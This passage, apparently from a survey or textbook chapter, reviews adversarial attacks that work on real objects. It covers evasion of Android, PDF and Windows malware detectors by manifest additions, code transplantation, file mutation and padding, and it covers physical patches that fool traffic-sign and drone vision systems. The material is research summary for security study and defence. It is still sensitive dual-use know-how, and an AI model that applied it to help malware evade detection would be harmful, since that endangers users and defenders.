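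The plausibility check π equals 1 if a person who inspects the object finds it realistic. An altered photograph might fail because of visible noise, and a program because of pages of meaningless code. Researchers can also try to make changes in ways that keep the object plausible, for example by copying code from real programs rather than inventing it.

Preprocessing is anything the defender may do to an object before classifying it, such as compressing images, filtering noise out of audio or removing code that never runs. A change that preprocessing would undo is of little use to an attacker. For instance, an attacker can list extra permissions in an Android app's manifest, the file that declares its components and the access it needs. Scano and colleagues regard such additions as safe for the app's behaviour because they introduce no code that runs. But *EvadeDroid* notes that a defender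 can discard unused manifest entries before classification, so an edit that preserves the app's semantics can still fail the condition on preprocessing.

Taken literally, the condition A(T(z)) = T(z) is stricter than an attacker needs. Lossy compression changes almost every photograph at least slightly, including unattacked ones. The attacker needs the classifier to still get the label wrong after preprocessing, or g(φ(A(T(z)))) < 0.

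In the journal version, Cortellazzi and colleagues replace the earlier formalism's "robustness to preprocessing" with "absent artifacts". Artifacts are traces that the transformations leave in the object, such as code that does nothing. The new name seems to fit the purpose better, because a trace can reveal an attack even if no preprocessing step removes it.

The four constraints in Γ apply to objects. The formalism uses a separate symbol, Ω, for constraints on feature vectors, such as a rule that a word count can't be negative. Γ determines Ω, because any rule that all valid objects obey, and that shows up in their features, also holds for their vectors. But some parts of Γ have no counterpart in Ω. For example, an app's feature vector may show that it has permission to send text messages without showing whether it still sends them. So a vector can satisfy Ω without belonging to any valid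 object.

### Side-effect features

Suppose an attacker has computed a perturbation δ and edits the object to produce it. To keep the object valid, the attacker may have to make further changes that also affect the features. The result is

φ(T(z)) = x + δ + η,

where η is the side-effect vector. Its nonzero entries are the side-effect features, which change only because the object had to satisfy Γ.

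Scano and colleagues show that an attacker who adds a single URL to an app may also change other features. Some attacks use software transplantation, which copies working code from one program into another. When such an attack takes a URL from a harmless app, it copies the whole class (a unit of code) that contains the URL. That class refers to others, so the attack also adds a placeholder version of Android's TelephonyManager class and a call to the function setRequestMethod. Scano and colleagues' own method avoids these additions by putting the URL into a small new function in an existing class. The side effects therefore depend on both the feature being changed and how the attacker changes it.

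The consequences are easy to calculate for a toy app detector with five features. Each feature is 1 if the app contains a particular item and 0 if it does not.

| Feature | Weight |
|---|---|
| Permission to send SMS messages | +3 |
| Advertising URL | −1 |
| Common library | −2 |
| Reflection | +1 |
| Help screen | −1 |

Reflection lets a program find and call a function by name while it runs, which can hide the call from someone reading the code. The bias is −0.5, and a positive score means malicious. Malware that makes money by sending text messages and has only the SMS permission has the vector (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) and a score of 3 − 0.5 = 2.5.

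An attack that can change any feature starts with the one that has the largest weight. Removing the SMS permission lowers the score to −0.5, so this one change is enough for the detector to label the app legitimate. But the malware can no longer send messages, which makes it worthless to its author.

The attacker therefore keeps the permission and adds other things. If each feature could be changed independently, adding the URL and the library would be enough, since 3 − 1 − 2 − 0.5 = −0.5. But if the library's code always uses reflection, adding the library also sets the reflection feature to 1, and the actual score is +0.5. The attacker then has to add a help screen as well to bring the score down to −0.5.

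| Changes the attacker makes | Score on paper | Score of the real app |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Remove SMS permission | −0.5 | −0.5, but the malware no longer works |
| Add URL and library | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Add URL, library and help screen | −1.5 | −0.5 |

The theoretical attack changes one feature, but the working attack changes four, with δ = (0, 1, 1, 0, 1) and η = (0, 0, 0, 1, 0) in the formalism's notation.

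Side effects are unrelated to the gradient, so they can help or harm the attacker. If the library had come with a help screen instead of reflection, adding the URL and the library would have produced a score of −1.5. Side effects can also differ between objects. An app that already used reflection would gain only the library feature.

An attacker can prepare for side effects by aiming for a lower score than necessary. In the example, adding only the URL and the library gives a predicted margin of 0.5, which reflection eliminates. Adding the help screen as well raises the predicted margin to 1.5, enough to offset the side effect. If the attacker has already found the lowest score that Ω allows, side effects can only leave the score unchanged or raise it, because the real app's vector must also satisfy Ω.

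### What an attack on features can establish

Pierazzi and colleagues proved two theorems about the relation between attacks on features and attacks on objects. The first gives a necessary condition. If some valid transformation makes the classifier label the object legitimate, then some perturbation that satisfies Ω does so too. In symbols,

if ∃T: T(z) ⊨ Γ and g(φ(T(z))) < 0, then ∃δ ⊨ Ω: g(x + δ) < 0.

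To see why, take the successful object T(z) and let δ = φ(T(z)) − x. This perturbation leads to a negative score, and it satisfies Ω because every valid object does. δ already includes any side effects.

The theorem is most useful when no attack on features exists. Suppose the SMS permission had a weight of 5 and the attacker had to keep it. Even with every helpful item added and no side effects, the score would be 5 − 1 − 2 − 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. A defender could conclude, without building any apps, that no working version of the malware would evade the detector. But the detector would also flag every legitimate messaging app with that permission.

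For this argument to work, Ω must contain only constraints that every valid object satisfies. A perturbation budget generally doesn't qualify, since a real attacker may be able to exceed it. The defender also has to prove that no suitable perturbation exists, and a gradient search that gets stuck doesn't prove it.

An attack that works on features may not be possible with a real object. If the malware author in the toy example could not add a help screen, the lowest score for a working app would be 0.5, although adding the URL and library in the feature vector would still succeed.

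The other theorem gives a sufficient condition. A real attack is certain to exist if some permitted perturbation succeeds,

∃δ* ⊨ Ω: g(x + δ*) < 0,

and if, in addition, a valid transformation can produce every permitted perturbation exactly:

∀δ ⊨ Ω, ∃T: T(z) ⊨ Γ and φ(T(z)) = x + δ.

The proof is that the requirement holds for every permitted perturbation, including δ*, so the corresponding transformation gives an object with the vector x + δ* and no side effects.

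The assumption of arbitrary feature change is that every permitted perturbation is realisable. If Ω only limits each feature to its own range, the attacker must be able to reach every combination in X₁ × X₂ × … × Xₙ, which is the set R(x) for an attacker with all three freedoms. Each vector must also come from a valid object. Pierazzi and colleagues give images as a case where this assumption holds, because an attacker can modify each pixel independently.

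In their proof, Pierazzi and colleagues describe the same requirement as the ability to change any one feature by any amount without affecting the others, so the attacker can build up a perturbation one feature at a time. This version is equivalent only if Ω constrains each feature separately. For example, a file's size and byte counts can't change one at a time, because the counts add up to the size. An attacker who changes several features together might still be able to reach every vector that obeys this rule.

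One successful attack requires much less than this. The attacker needs a single transformation T for which T(z) ⊨ Γ and g(φ(T(z))) < 0, and it makes no difference whether other perturbations are realisable. The toy detector has few enough vectors to check this by hand:

- Its five features allow 32 vectors, of which the detector labels 19 legitimate.
- Only 16 of the 32 keep the SMS permission, and the detector labels four of these legitimate.
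- Three of those four contain the library without reflection, which no real app can do.
- The remaining vector is (1, 1, 1, 1, 1), the successful attack.

So the sufficient condition fails in this example, but the malware still gets through.

Pierazzi and colleagues ask that the attacker know how to produce any perturbation because a suitable transformation may exist without the attacker knowing about it. An attacker who can produce any perturbation can compute δ* with an ordinary attack on features and then carry it out. Without that ability, the attacker has to search among the available transformations, and the search may fail even though a solution exists.

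A corollary to the theorem covers attackers who can produce arbitrary changes in only some of the features. They can search for an attack that changes only those features, and any attack they find will be realisable. Lowd and Meek similarly restricted their spammer to word lists, but they didn't require every combination of words to make a readable email.

The restriction can also exclude attacks that would work. In the toy detector, the attacker can add the URL, reflection or the help screen without changing anything else, so the corollary limits the search to those three features. The attacker can't add the library without reflection and can't remove the SMS permission. The lowest score the search can reach is 3 − 1 − 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so it finds no attack. The attack that works uses the library and accepts its side effect. If a test limited to independently controllable features finds an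 attack, the detector is vulnerable, but finding none doesn't show that the detector is safe.

### Searching among actions

An attacker can avoid both the inverse mapping and the requirement of independent features by searching among edits to the object. For example, the attacker can try random changes, observe how they affect the score and build on those that help. Scano and colleagues do this with a genetic algorithm when the attacker can't see inside the detector. The algorithm starts with several candidate lists of edits, builds the app that results from each and queries the detector for its score. It then alters and recombines the most promising lists. The attacker doesn't need to know φ, since each score already reflects any side effects of the edits.

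If the attacker knows the detector, gradients can guide the choice of edits. Scano and colleagues use a table E with one row for each feature and one column for each action. An entry is 1 if the action adds the feature, −1 if it hides the feature and 0 if it has no effect. If t is a list with a 1 for each action the attacker takes and a 0 for each action not taken, the new feature vector is

x′ = x + Π(Et).

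The function Π keeps each feature within its allowed values. It is needed, for example, when two actions add the same feature, because the sum would be 2 but the feature can only be 0 or 1.

For a linear detector with weights w, the product wᵀE estimates how much each action changes the score, including its side effects. The available actions in the toy example have these effects:

| Action | Intended effect on score | Side effect | Total |
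|---|---|---|---|
| Add URL | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Add library | −2 | +1 | −1 |
| Add help screen | −1 | 0 | −1 |

The table shows that the library, the URL and the help screen are equally useful, and that the attacker needs all three to get from 2.5 to −0.5. A gradient over features makes the library look twice as useful as either of the others.

Scano and colleagues give an example in which ignoring side effects leads an attacker to choose the wrong action. The detector has three features, and the attacker may take only one action. Hiding the second feature appears to lower the score most, but it also adds the third feature, which cancels the reduction. The other available action is better because it lowers the score by 0.5.

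The method depends on knowing the side effects before making the edits. Pierazzi and colleagues considered it generally infeasible to predict them for mappings that are neither invertible nor differentiable. Scano and colleagues disagree about Drebin, finding that simple string matching is enough to identify which features each action adds or hides.

The two positions can be reconciled, because an attacker can sometimes predict side effects, depending on both the feature mapping and the edits. Pierazzi and colleagues were making a general point, and their own Android attack transplanted large pieces of code whose dependencies were hard to foresee. DroidBreaker's edits are small and designed to affect little else, and Drebin's features mostly correspond to named items that an attacker can look for. String matching would not predict how an edit changes a feature such as a file's entropy, which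 depends on how often each byte value occurs in the whole file.

Searching over actions also changes what the budget measures. Scano and colleagues limit the number of actions, while an L0 budget limits the number of changed features. The successful attack on the toy detector takes three actions and changes four features. Adding a larger library might change 50 features and still count as one action. Neither number measures the attacker's effort exactly, but the number of actions is closer because features that change as a side effect take no extra work.

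## Independent control of pixels in images

An attacker who submits a picture as a file comes very close to having all three freedoms. They can set the brightness of any pixel without affecting the others. The attacker loses much of this control when the classifier gets its pictures from a camera, because they can alter only what the camera captures.

### Editing an image file

Inception v3, an image classifier that appears in many attack papers, takes pictures of 299 × 299 pixels. Each pixel has three numbers, for red, green and blue, so a picture is a list of 268,203 numbers. In an ordinary file, these are whole numbers from 0 to 255. If the attacker uploads the picture in a lossless format such as PNG, which preserves every number exactly, the reachable set is

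R(x) = {0, 1, …, 255}ⁿ, with n = 268,203.

Any combination of pixel values is a valid image, although most combinations look like coloured static. An attacker can therefore set each value independently of the others, as long as it is one of 256 levels.

The file format can limit this freedom. JPEG compression divides a picture into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, describes each block as a mixture of 64 wave patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern. Changing one pixel alters the strengths of many patterns, and rounding those strengths can alter other pixels in the block. An attacker who has to submit a JPEG can still choose from an enormous number of pictures, but generally can't change one pixel and leave its neighbours exactly as they were.

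### Whole-number pixels

The Carlini and Wagner attack searches over continuous pixel values between 0 and 1, but the levels in an image file are 1/255 (about 0.0039) apart. After the search, Carlini and Wagner round 255(xᵢ + δᵢ) to the nearest whole number for each pixel i, which moves the pixel by up to half a level. This rounding hardly matters for a crude attack such as the fast gradient sign method, which shifts pixels by 25.5 levels when its step is 0.1.

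Carlini and Wagner's own changes are much smaller. When they attacked Inception v3 with randomly chosen target labels, the average L2 distance was 0.96. Spread evenly over all the numbers in the picture, that would be

0.96 / √268,203 ≈ 0.0019

per number, or about 0.47 of a level, and rounding would erase it completely. The actual changes are uneven, so some survive.

If rounding makes the attack less effective, Carlini and Wagner repair the image with a greedy search that changes one pixel value at a time. They report that this search never failed, and their published success rates are for images after rounding. They could even give an ImageNet picture any label by changing only the lowest bit of each pixel value, which changes the value by one level. The restriction to whole numbers therefore does little to limit an attacker.

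In *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem*, Bu, Duan and colleagues (2019) reviewed 35 methods for finding adversarial images and found that 29 ignored rounding. They also ran 20 publicly available programs at their default settings and compared success rates before and after converting the resulting images to whole-number pixel values. Success rates fell for 14 programs, and for eight of them they fell by more than half. The table gives five of the results. DeepFool repeatedly steps towards the nearest boundary between labels, and ZOO estimates gradients from a classifier's outputs.

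| Program | Dataset | Success before rounding | Success after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner, L2 | ImageNet | 100% | 10% |
| DeepFool | ImageNet | 100% | 23% |
| ZOO | ImageNet | 58% | 6% |
| Saliency map | ImageNet | 96% | 96% |
| Fast gradient sign | MNIST | 98.61% | 98.58% |

Rounding pixel values to whole numbers doesn't affect the saliency-map attack, because it sets pixels to their minimum or maximum, which are already whole numbers. The fast gradient sign program used a step of 0.3, or 76.5 levels. When Bu and colleagues changed the step to 76 levels, the small loss from rounding disappeared.

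Bu and colleagues found the drop from 100% to 10% by testing the program's output at default settings, presumably without the repair search, so it probably doesn't contradict Carlini and Wagner's report that their repair never failed. The drop is what someone would see after running the program and saving the result. Bu and colleagues mention users who had asked online why their adversarial examples stopped working after saving.

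Rounding pixel values does little to hinder an attacker who plans for it. Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues (2019) argue in *Walking on the Edge* that an adversarial image "is above all an image" and must fit into bytes if the attacker wants to publish it. They tested their attack on 1,000 ImageNet pictures with 100 search steps. When they rounded only at the end, the attack succeeded every time with an average L2 distance of 1.43. Rounding after every step cut the distance to 0.32, still with complete success, because later steps could correct earlier rounding errors. Adjusting the length of each step to allow for rounding cut it further, to 0.28.

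Other solutions change how the attack rounds or searches. *DMS* (2024) uses the gradient to decide how to round each pixel, so that rounding helps the attack. Bu and colleagues' method searches directly among images with whole-number pixel values, needs only the classifier's output probabilities, and succeeded on close to 100% of attempts.

### Resizing, compression and other preprocessing

A classifier rarely processes an uploaded file as it arrives. It may decode, resize and compress the picture, and then it rescales the pixel values. Bu and colleagues list three ways that common software rescales a pixel value i: i/255 − 0.5, 2i/255 − 1, and i minus the average for the training images. An outsider may not know which one a service uses. This matters for an attack program that works on the rescaled values and then has to convert them back, though it doesn't restrict which files the attacker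 can upload.

Resizing can remove a perturbation entirely. If a service averages each block of four pixels, changes of +4, −4, +4 and −4 levels cancel out and the classifier's input stays the same, whereas raising all four pixels by 4 levels raises the average by 4. An attacker who doesn't know the resizing method may therefore choose a perturbation that resizing mostly removes.

Compression and blurring have a similar effect on fine patterns. *Protecting JPEG Images Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018) describes earlier work in which JPEG compression, blur, added noise and changes in contrast or brightness restored some of the correct labels. It also reports that stronger compression improves accuracy on attacked images up to a point and then reduces it. Heavy preprocessing also removes details that the classifier needs.

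An attacker can still set each pixel of the uploaded file when the system preprocesses it. Preprocessing changes the function from the file to the score, so an attack designed for the neural network alone may fail where an attack designed for the whole system would work.

### From pixels to surfaces

In early experiments, some adversarial images still fooled the classifier after being printed and photographed. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) points out that attackers therefore no longer needed direct access to the data fed into the model. Attacking through a camera also meant giving up direct control of that data.

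Someone who puts a sticker on a road sign chooses the sticker's colours. The camera's position determines which pixels show the sticker, and the printer, the light and the camera determine how its colours appear in them. The attacker also loses some independent control over pixels. In a simple camera model, an object of width W at distance d is fW/d pixels wide in the image, where f depends on the lens and sensor. If f = 1,000, a sign 0.75 metres wide is 150 pixels wide at 5 metres and 30 pixels wide at 25 metres. A pattern of 150 printed columns across the sign could give each column its own pixel at 5 metres, but at 25 metres five columns blend into each pixel and fine detail averages out.

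These losses make small perturbations unreliable. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) notes that physical attacks typically need substantially larger changes than digital ones to still work after a camera captures them. Attackers often use an adversarial patch, a pattern that covers a limited area but can greatly change the colours inside it.

An early example was a pair of eyeglass frames. In *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), Sharif and colleagues printed patterns on frames that caused face-recognition systems to miss the wearer or identify them as someone else. Printers can't reproduce every colour on a screen, so the search included a non-printability score. If the pattern has colours c₁, c₂ and so on, and Q is a set of colours the printer can produce, the score is

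NPS = Σⱼ Π |cⱼ − q|, with the product over all q in Q.

A colour in Q adds nothing to the score, while one far from every colour in Q adds a lot. If a printer could produce only the grey levels 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, for example, a spot at 0.5 would add nothing, and a spot at 0.7 would add 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.024. Including this score in the attack's objective steers the search towards printable patterns.

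Attacks on road signs had to work at different distances and from a moving car. *The Outline of Deception* credits Eykholt and colleagues with the first study of how well traffic-sign classifiers resist such attacks. They modelled plausible physical variation, computed a pattern that would work across it, and put printed black and white stickers on real signs. In their 2018 paper, *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, they reported that the classifier gave a stop sign with stickers the label they had chosen in 84.8% of video frames from a moving car.

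### Optimising over many views

The usual method for making a pattern work under varied conditions is Expectation over Transformation. Let p be the printed pattern, v a set of viewing conditions and c(p, v) the resulting camera image. With a score g that is negative when the attack succeeds, the attacker solves

minimise the average of g(c(p, v)) over many simulated v.

At each step, the program picks random conditions, such as rotation, size, perspective and brightness, and simulates how the pattern would look under them. It then averages the gradients and adjusts the pattern.

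Suppose one pattern scores −3 from the front and 3 from the side, and another scores −1 from both. Optimising only for the front view selects the first pattern, which fails from the side. Optimising the average over both views selects the second, because its average is −1 and the first pattern's is 0. But the best average doesn't guarantee success from every view, since a third pattern that scored −7 from the front and 3 from the side would have the best average, −2, and still fail from the side.

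Simulation can also mispredict which views a patch will work from. *AdvScene* (Yuan and Zhang, 2026) criticises tests that paste a distorted patch onto a flat image, because these may keep the patch readable where a real one would be too oblique or too small. Its method builds a 3D model of a real scene from photographs, attaches a fixed patch to an object in it and renders the scene from other positions. In seven scenes where a physical patch was also photographed, the 3D method's results were 99.30% consistent with the photographs, compared with 93.54% for the flat method. The flat method's worst errors came at close, oblique angles, where it could predict high success although the physical patch almost never worked.

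Yuan and Zhang tested existing kinds of patch in 59 scenes of everyday objects and 28 driving scenes. Patches that worked from the view they were designed for often failed outside a narrow range of angles and distances. Optimising over simulated views that were consistent with the scene's geometry widened this range, whereas the non-printability score mainly affected whether the patch could be printed accurately.

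Reports of successful physical attacks therefore need to include the viewing conditions. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) reports 20 trials at each combination of distance and angle for printed patches that hide people from detectors. The patches worked best from straight ahead and at 1 to 1.5 metres. That distance may be realistic for an indoor camera, but a car has to detect pedestrians from much further away.

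Attackers can also use light displays instead of print. In *The Spectrum Strikes Back*, Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues (2026) used a persistence-of-vision display, in which rapidly moving lights blend into an image. It emits near-infrared light, which people can't see but some cameras record, and the attacker can change its content remotely. The researchers report high success rates against 12 machine-learning models at distances of up to 20 metres, and propose a filter that blocks near-infrared light, which would remove this attacker's control without changing the classifier.

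### Tests on commercial systems

Most of these experiments used models that the researchers had chosen and could examine. A commercial product has an unknown model, its own camera and software that decides what to do with each detection. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports the first physical attack on a commercial classification system, using altered speed-limit signs that consistently fooled a car in real driving conditions. The result showed that such an attack was possible, but it did not measure how often published attacks would work on other cars.

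*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), which appeared at the NDSS security conference in 2025, reported the first large-scale measurement of physical attacks on commercial traffic-sign systems. Some published attacks worked reliably against certain functions of these systems but did not generalise, and overall success rates were much lower than expected.

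According to the researchers, the likely cause is that many commercial systems remember a sign's location after detecting it and keep displaying the sign until the car has passed. An attack that hides a stop sign therefore has to work for the whole approach, because a single correct detection can be enough to defeat it. Suppose the attack hides the sign in 95% of frames, the car processes 50 frames and the frames are independent. The chance that the system never detects the sign is then 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. Real frames resemble their neighbours, so the true figure would differ, but a high success rate per frame doesn't imply a high success rate per drive. Eykholt and colleagues' attack succeeded in 84.8% of frames, so the classifier might have read the stop sign correctly in roughly one frame in seven.

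Memory instead helps attacks that make a car detect a sign that isn't there. If a pattern produces a false detection in only 5% of frames, the chance of at least one in 50 frames is about 92%, under the same assumption. A system that requires several detections in a row would be harder to fool.

A later attack of this second kind did far better. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, used an image generator to make pictures that resembled logos or street art but that sign detectors read as traffic signs. They tested two commercial systems on a sunny afternoon, with the picture in front of the car or to one side. They drove past ten times in each scenario, moving the car away and clearing the system's memory between runs. The car's display showed a false 5 km/h limit or children's crossing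 sign in 97% of runs. In a survey of 121 people, 21% mistook one of the pictures for a real sign.

Ma and colleagues also provide evidence about why older attacks transfer badly. In a digital simulation, an earlier pixel-based attack succeeded 98.6% of the time on the detector it was designed for, but averaged only 17.0% across eight detectors. The simulation involved no printer or camera, and the attacker had the same control over the pattern in every case, so the drop came from attacking unfamiliar models. At least part of the difference between laboratory and product results is therefore probably due to what the attacker knows about the model, rather than to the loss of control over pixels.

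Preprocessing didn't reliably stop the new attack. In tests on one detector, strong compression, blurring and added noise prevented only some of the false detections. A defence called NutNet, which looks for suspicious patches, reduced the attack's success rate to 44%, but the detector then recognised only 4% of genuine signs. A more cautious defence preserved 97% of genuine detections but left the attack with an 83% success rate.

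A car that shows a false sign on its dashboard won't necessarily make a dangerous manoeuvre. Ma and colleagues studied braking only in a driving simulator, where their attack made the car stop in all ten runs and three other attacks never did. They attribute the difference mainly to range. In a physical comparison, their pattern worked from as far as 30 metres. One of the older patterns worked from about 15 metres, which would leave the car less time to react.

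*FlyTrap* (2025) describes a patterned umbrella that causes camera drones to fly dangerously close to the person they are following, and reports tests on commercial models from DJI and HoverAir. That person can point the umbrella at the drone, which gives them more control over the viewing angle than someone who leaves a sticker on a traffic sign.

The low success rates in the large-scale measurement and the 97% in Ma and colleagues' tests come from different attacks, so comparing them doesn't show whether commercial systems have become safer or weaker. Given the low rates, researchers can't assume that an attack will succeed as often on a product as in the laboratory. The 97% shows that a product's resistance to older attacks is weak evidence that it will resist newer ones. Neither result isolates the effect of losing control over individual pixels. To measure that, researchers would have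 to attack the same system both with edited image files and with printed objects placed in front of its camera.

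## Keeping programs and documents working

Very few lists of bytes make a working program, unlike lists of brightness values, which always make a valid picture. Demetrio, Biggio and colleagues (2021) explain in *Functionality-preserving Black-box Optimization of Adversarial Windows Malware* that a Windows program file starts with a two-byte signature and stores the position of its main header a little further on. If either value is wrong, Windows treats the file as corrupt and doesn't run it. Changing one byte can therefore disable malware, but adding a megabyte of data to the end of the same file may not affect what it does.

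Even saving a file again can break it. In *Automatically Evading Classifiers*, Xu, Qi and Evans (2016) loaded 1,414 malicious PDFs into a program and wrote them out again before making any deliberate changes. Eleven of them stopped behaving maliciously.

### Why adding is easier than removing

An attacker would like to check automatically that a changed program still does what the original did. No algorithm can do this for every pair of programs, so program equivalence is called undecidable. Suppose a program runs a long calculation and then deletes a file. Removing the deletion leaves the program's behavior unchanged only if the calculation never finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide for every calculation whether it finishes.

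Attackers can test whether each changed program still works, though the tests may miss something, or they can limit themselves to changes they know won't break it, such as changes to data that the program never loads.

Removing something from a malicious program is usually more likely to break it than adding something, because the code may rely on what was removed. Additions also require less access. Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, point out that ready-made tools can add sections to a Windows program automatically. Removing an imported function requires the source code, which someone who rents malware from its author may not have.

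An addition can still change what a program does. For example, an Android app can declare that it opens PDF files, and the phone may then offer that app whenever the user opens a PDF. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues left such declarations out of their own attack for this reason in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019). They also describe an earlier attack, by Yang and colleagues, that broke most of the apps it changed, on average after ten or more modifications.

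### Adding lines to a manifest

Grosse, Papernot and colleagues adapted the saliency-map attack to Android apps in *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification* (2016). They trained neural networks on the Drebin dataset, which has 123,453 benign and 5,560 malicious apps, each represented by 545,333 binary features. In each round, the attack finds the absent feature that would most increase the network's "benign" output and changes it from 0 to 1.

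To keep the malware working, Grosse and colleagues added only features that come from the app's manifest. Each addition takes one extra line and, they argue, doesn't interfere with the code. They also added at most 20 features per app. The average malicious app in the dataset has 62 features and a quarter have 83 or more, so an average app with 20 additions still has an ordinary number of features.

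Depending on the network, the attack succeeded on 35% to 84% of the malware that the network had detected, and needed an average of 10.5 to 17.8 additions. The conference version, *Adversarial examples for malware detection* (2017), reports a 63% success rate. These rates are all well below the 97% that the original attack achieved on handwritten digits.

The attack could change only the features that come from the manifest, which are about 43% of the total, and not those taken from the code. When Grosse and colleagues trained networks on manifest features alone, the attack's success rate rose from about 62% to as much as 99%. This shows that the code features had been protecting the detector, at least against an attacker who edits only the manifest.

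This attacker can change each feature almost independently of the others, because each added line adds one item and little else. But Pierazzi and colleagues note that the additions are easy to remove, because the app never uses the added permissions and has no code for the added components.

### Mutating PDFs and testing the results

Xu and colleagues made random changes to malicious PDFs and discarded the files that stopped working. A PDF is a tree of objects, such as pages, fonts and scripts. The attack deletes, inserts and replaces objects, taking new ones from three harmless PDFs. It opens each variant in a sandbox, an isolated virtual machine with an old version of Adobe Reader, and records which web addresses and hosts the file tries to contact. A variant counts as still malicious if it tries to contact the same ones as the original. The next round starts mainly from working variants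 that the classifier scored as least suspicious.

Xu and colleagues attacked two published detectors, Hidost and a reimplementation of PDFrate. PDFrate uses 135 features, such as the number of objects and their positions in the file. Hidost checks whether each of 6,087 paths through the object tree is present. The attack needed only the detectors' scores, and it evaded both with all 500 test files. On one desktop computer, it took less than six days for PDFrate (16 minutes per file on average) and about two days for Hidost (5 minutes per file).

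Those 500 files came from an archive of 10,980. Most of the others were dropped because they showed no network activity in the sandbox, which reflects the test environment more than how easy they would be to disguise. Hidost had also missed 882 of the 1,384 files that remained at that point, and an attacker doesn't need to alter a file that already evades detection. The sandbox checked only network behaviour, so a variant could have lost some other function unnoticed. Xu and colleagues argue that real malware authors can design a check for what their own malware is meant to do.

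In one case, inserting several page objects lowered PDFrate's score from 0.998 to 0.43, below its threshold of 0.5. The number of fonts rose from 0 to 70, the number of pages from 1 to 68 and the file size from about 36,000 to 504,000 bytes. The font count had the largest effect. Most malicious PDFs in the training data contained no text, because their authors had no reason to include any, and the classifier had learned to treat missing text as a sign of malware.

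These results also weaken the case for assuming that attackers can only add content. Of the 2,859 variants that evaded Hidost, 761 only added features, 21 only deleted them and 2,077 did both. Some deletions don't stop a malicious document from working. For example, the PDF reader runs an embedded script even if the keyword /JavaScript is missing, so an attacker can lower the count of that keyword and keep the script.

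Hidost's designers had tested it against what they considered the strongest conceivable imitation of benign files, and the number of malicious files it missed rose only from 28 to 30 out of 5,000. According to Xu and colleagues, that test changed feature vectors, allowed only insertions and produced no PDFs. The attack on real files was much more successful, partly because it could delete objects and search more widely. An attack on features can therefore understate the danger if it is more restricted than a real attacker would be.

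An attacker who edits the object tree can raise or lower many features, but can rarely change one without changing others. Adding a page, for example, changes the object count, the file size and the positions of other objects. Defenders can't strip out pages and fonts, because legitimate documents need them. Xu and colleagues instead recommend not using such features for classification, though they suspect that nearly all the features in both detectors are easy to manipulate.

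### Adding content that never runs

Testing every variant in a sandbox is slow, and some malware stays inactive when it detects a virtual machine. Demetrio and colleagues avoided these tests by making only changes that can't affect how a Windows program runs. They copied content from harmless programs and put it at the end of the malicious file or in new sections, where the program never executes it.

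Let s₁ to sₖ be the fractions that the attacker copies from k harmless sections, each between 0 and 1, and let c₁ to cₖ be the sizes of those sections. With z for the original file and z ⊕ s for the file with the copied content, the attack solves

minimise g(φ(z ⊕ s)) + λ(c₁s₁ + c₂s₂ + … + cₖsₖ).

The first term is the detector's score, and the second penalises the amount of added content. A larger λ gives smaller files that are less likely to evade detection. A genetic algorithm searches for good fractions within a limited number of queries, and an adapted version works even if the detector returns only a label.

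The attack bypassed two well-known research detectors with few queries. One, MalConv, processes a file's raw bytes, and the other computes 2,381 features from the file. Demetrio and colleagues then tested the altered files on commercial antivirus products, which the attack had not targeted, and the files evaded more than 12 engines on average.

The attacker has almost no direct control over individual features here, because any added block increases the file size and changes the entropy and the proportion of each byte value. But a search guided by scores doesn't need that control.

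A defender could cut off data after the last section. Content in a new section is harder to discard safely, since a program may load data from any of its sections while it runs. MalConv processes only the first two megabytes of a file, so padding at the end of a three-megabyte program would not affect its score.

### Transplanting code from real apps

A person or a simple filter may flag unused permissions and meaningless padding as suspicious. Pierazzi and colleagues therefore took working pieces of code from benign Android apps and inserted them into malicious ones.

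They first listed the 500 features that the detector most strongly associated with benign apps. For each feature, they extracted up to five pieces of code, along with any other code each piece needed to work. To measure side effects in advance, they inserted each piece into an almost empty app and recorded which features appeared. They discarded any piece whose features would have made an app look more malicious overall.

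For each malicious app, the attack chose the pieces of code that would lower the score most, after ignoring features the app already had. No piece could add more than one permission or any that Android classes as dangerous. The new code never ran because it sat behind conditions that are always false when the app runs. These conditions are hard for an analysis program to resolve, so a defender couldn't easily identify the code as dead. Pierazzi and colleagues also installed and started the altered apps on an emulator, the kind of basic check that Scano and colleagues criticise.

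The dataset contained 152,632 benign and 17,625 malicious apps from 2017 and 2018. Pierazzi and colleagues used a random 66% for training and the rest for testing. They attacked Drebin, a linear support vector machine (SVM), and Sec-SVM, a hardened version that Demontis and colleagues had designed to make evasion require more feature changes. The attacker knew everything about both.

The test set contained 5,952 malicious apps. Without any attack, the ordinary detector caught 5,330 of them and Sec-SVM caught 4,108, so the hardening had already reduced detection. Pierazzi and colleagues attacked only the apps that each detector had caught. In one version the attack stopped as soon as the score fell below the threshold, and in the other it continued until the score was typical of benign apps.

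| Detector | Target score | Apps processed without a tool error | Evasion among those apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SVM | Just below the threshold | 89.5% | 100% |
| Ordinary SVM | Typical of benign apps | 85.0% | 100% |
| Sec-SVM | Just below the threshold | 80.4% | 100% |
| Sec-SVM | Typical of benign apps | 73.3% | 100% |

Inserting the code usually took less than 100 seconds per app and never more than 2,000 seconds, or about 33 minutes.

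The 100% success rate excludes apps on which FlowDroid, the research software used for the transplants, failed. For example, it sometimes couldn't write out a large app made for an old version of Android. Pierazzi and colleagues attribute all such failures to bugs and unusual cases in the software, and say the failures don't limit the attack in theory. Excluding them is reasonable when testing whether the detectors can withstand this kind of change, since a better tool would presumably process more apps. But someone using the same tool would have succeeded with only 73.3% to 89.5% of the detected malware. The failures were also more frequent in the versions that needed more changes, so hardening may have made the attack harder.

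### Why more feature changes needn't mean more work

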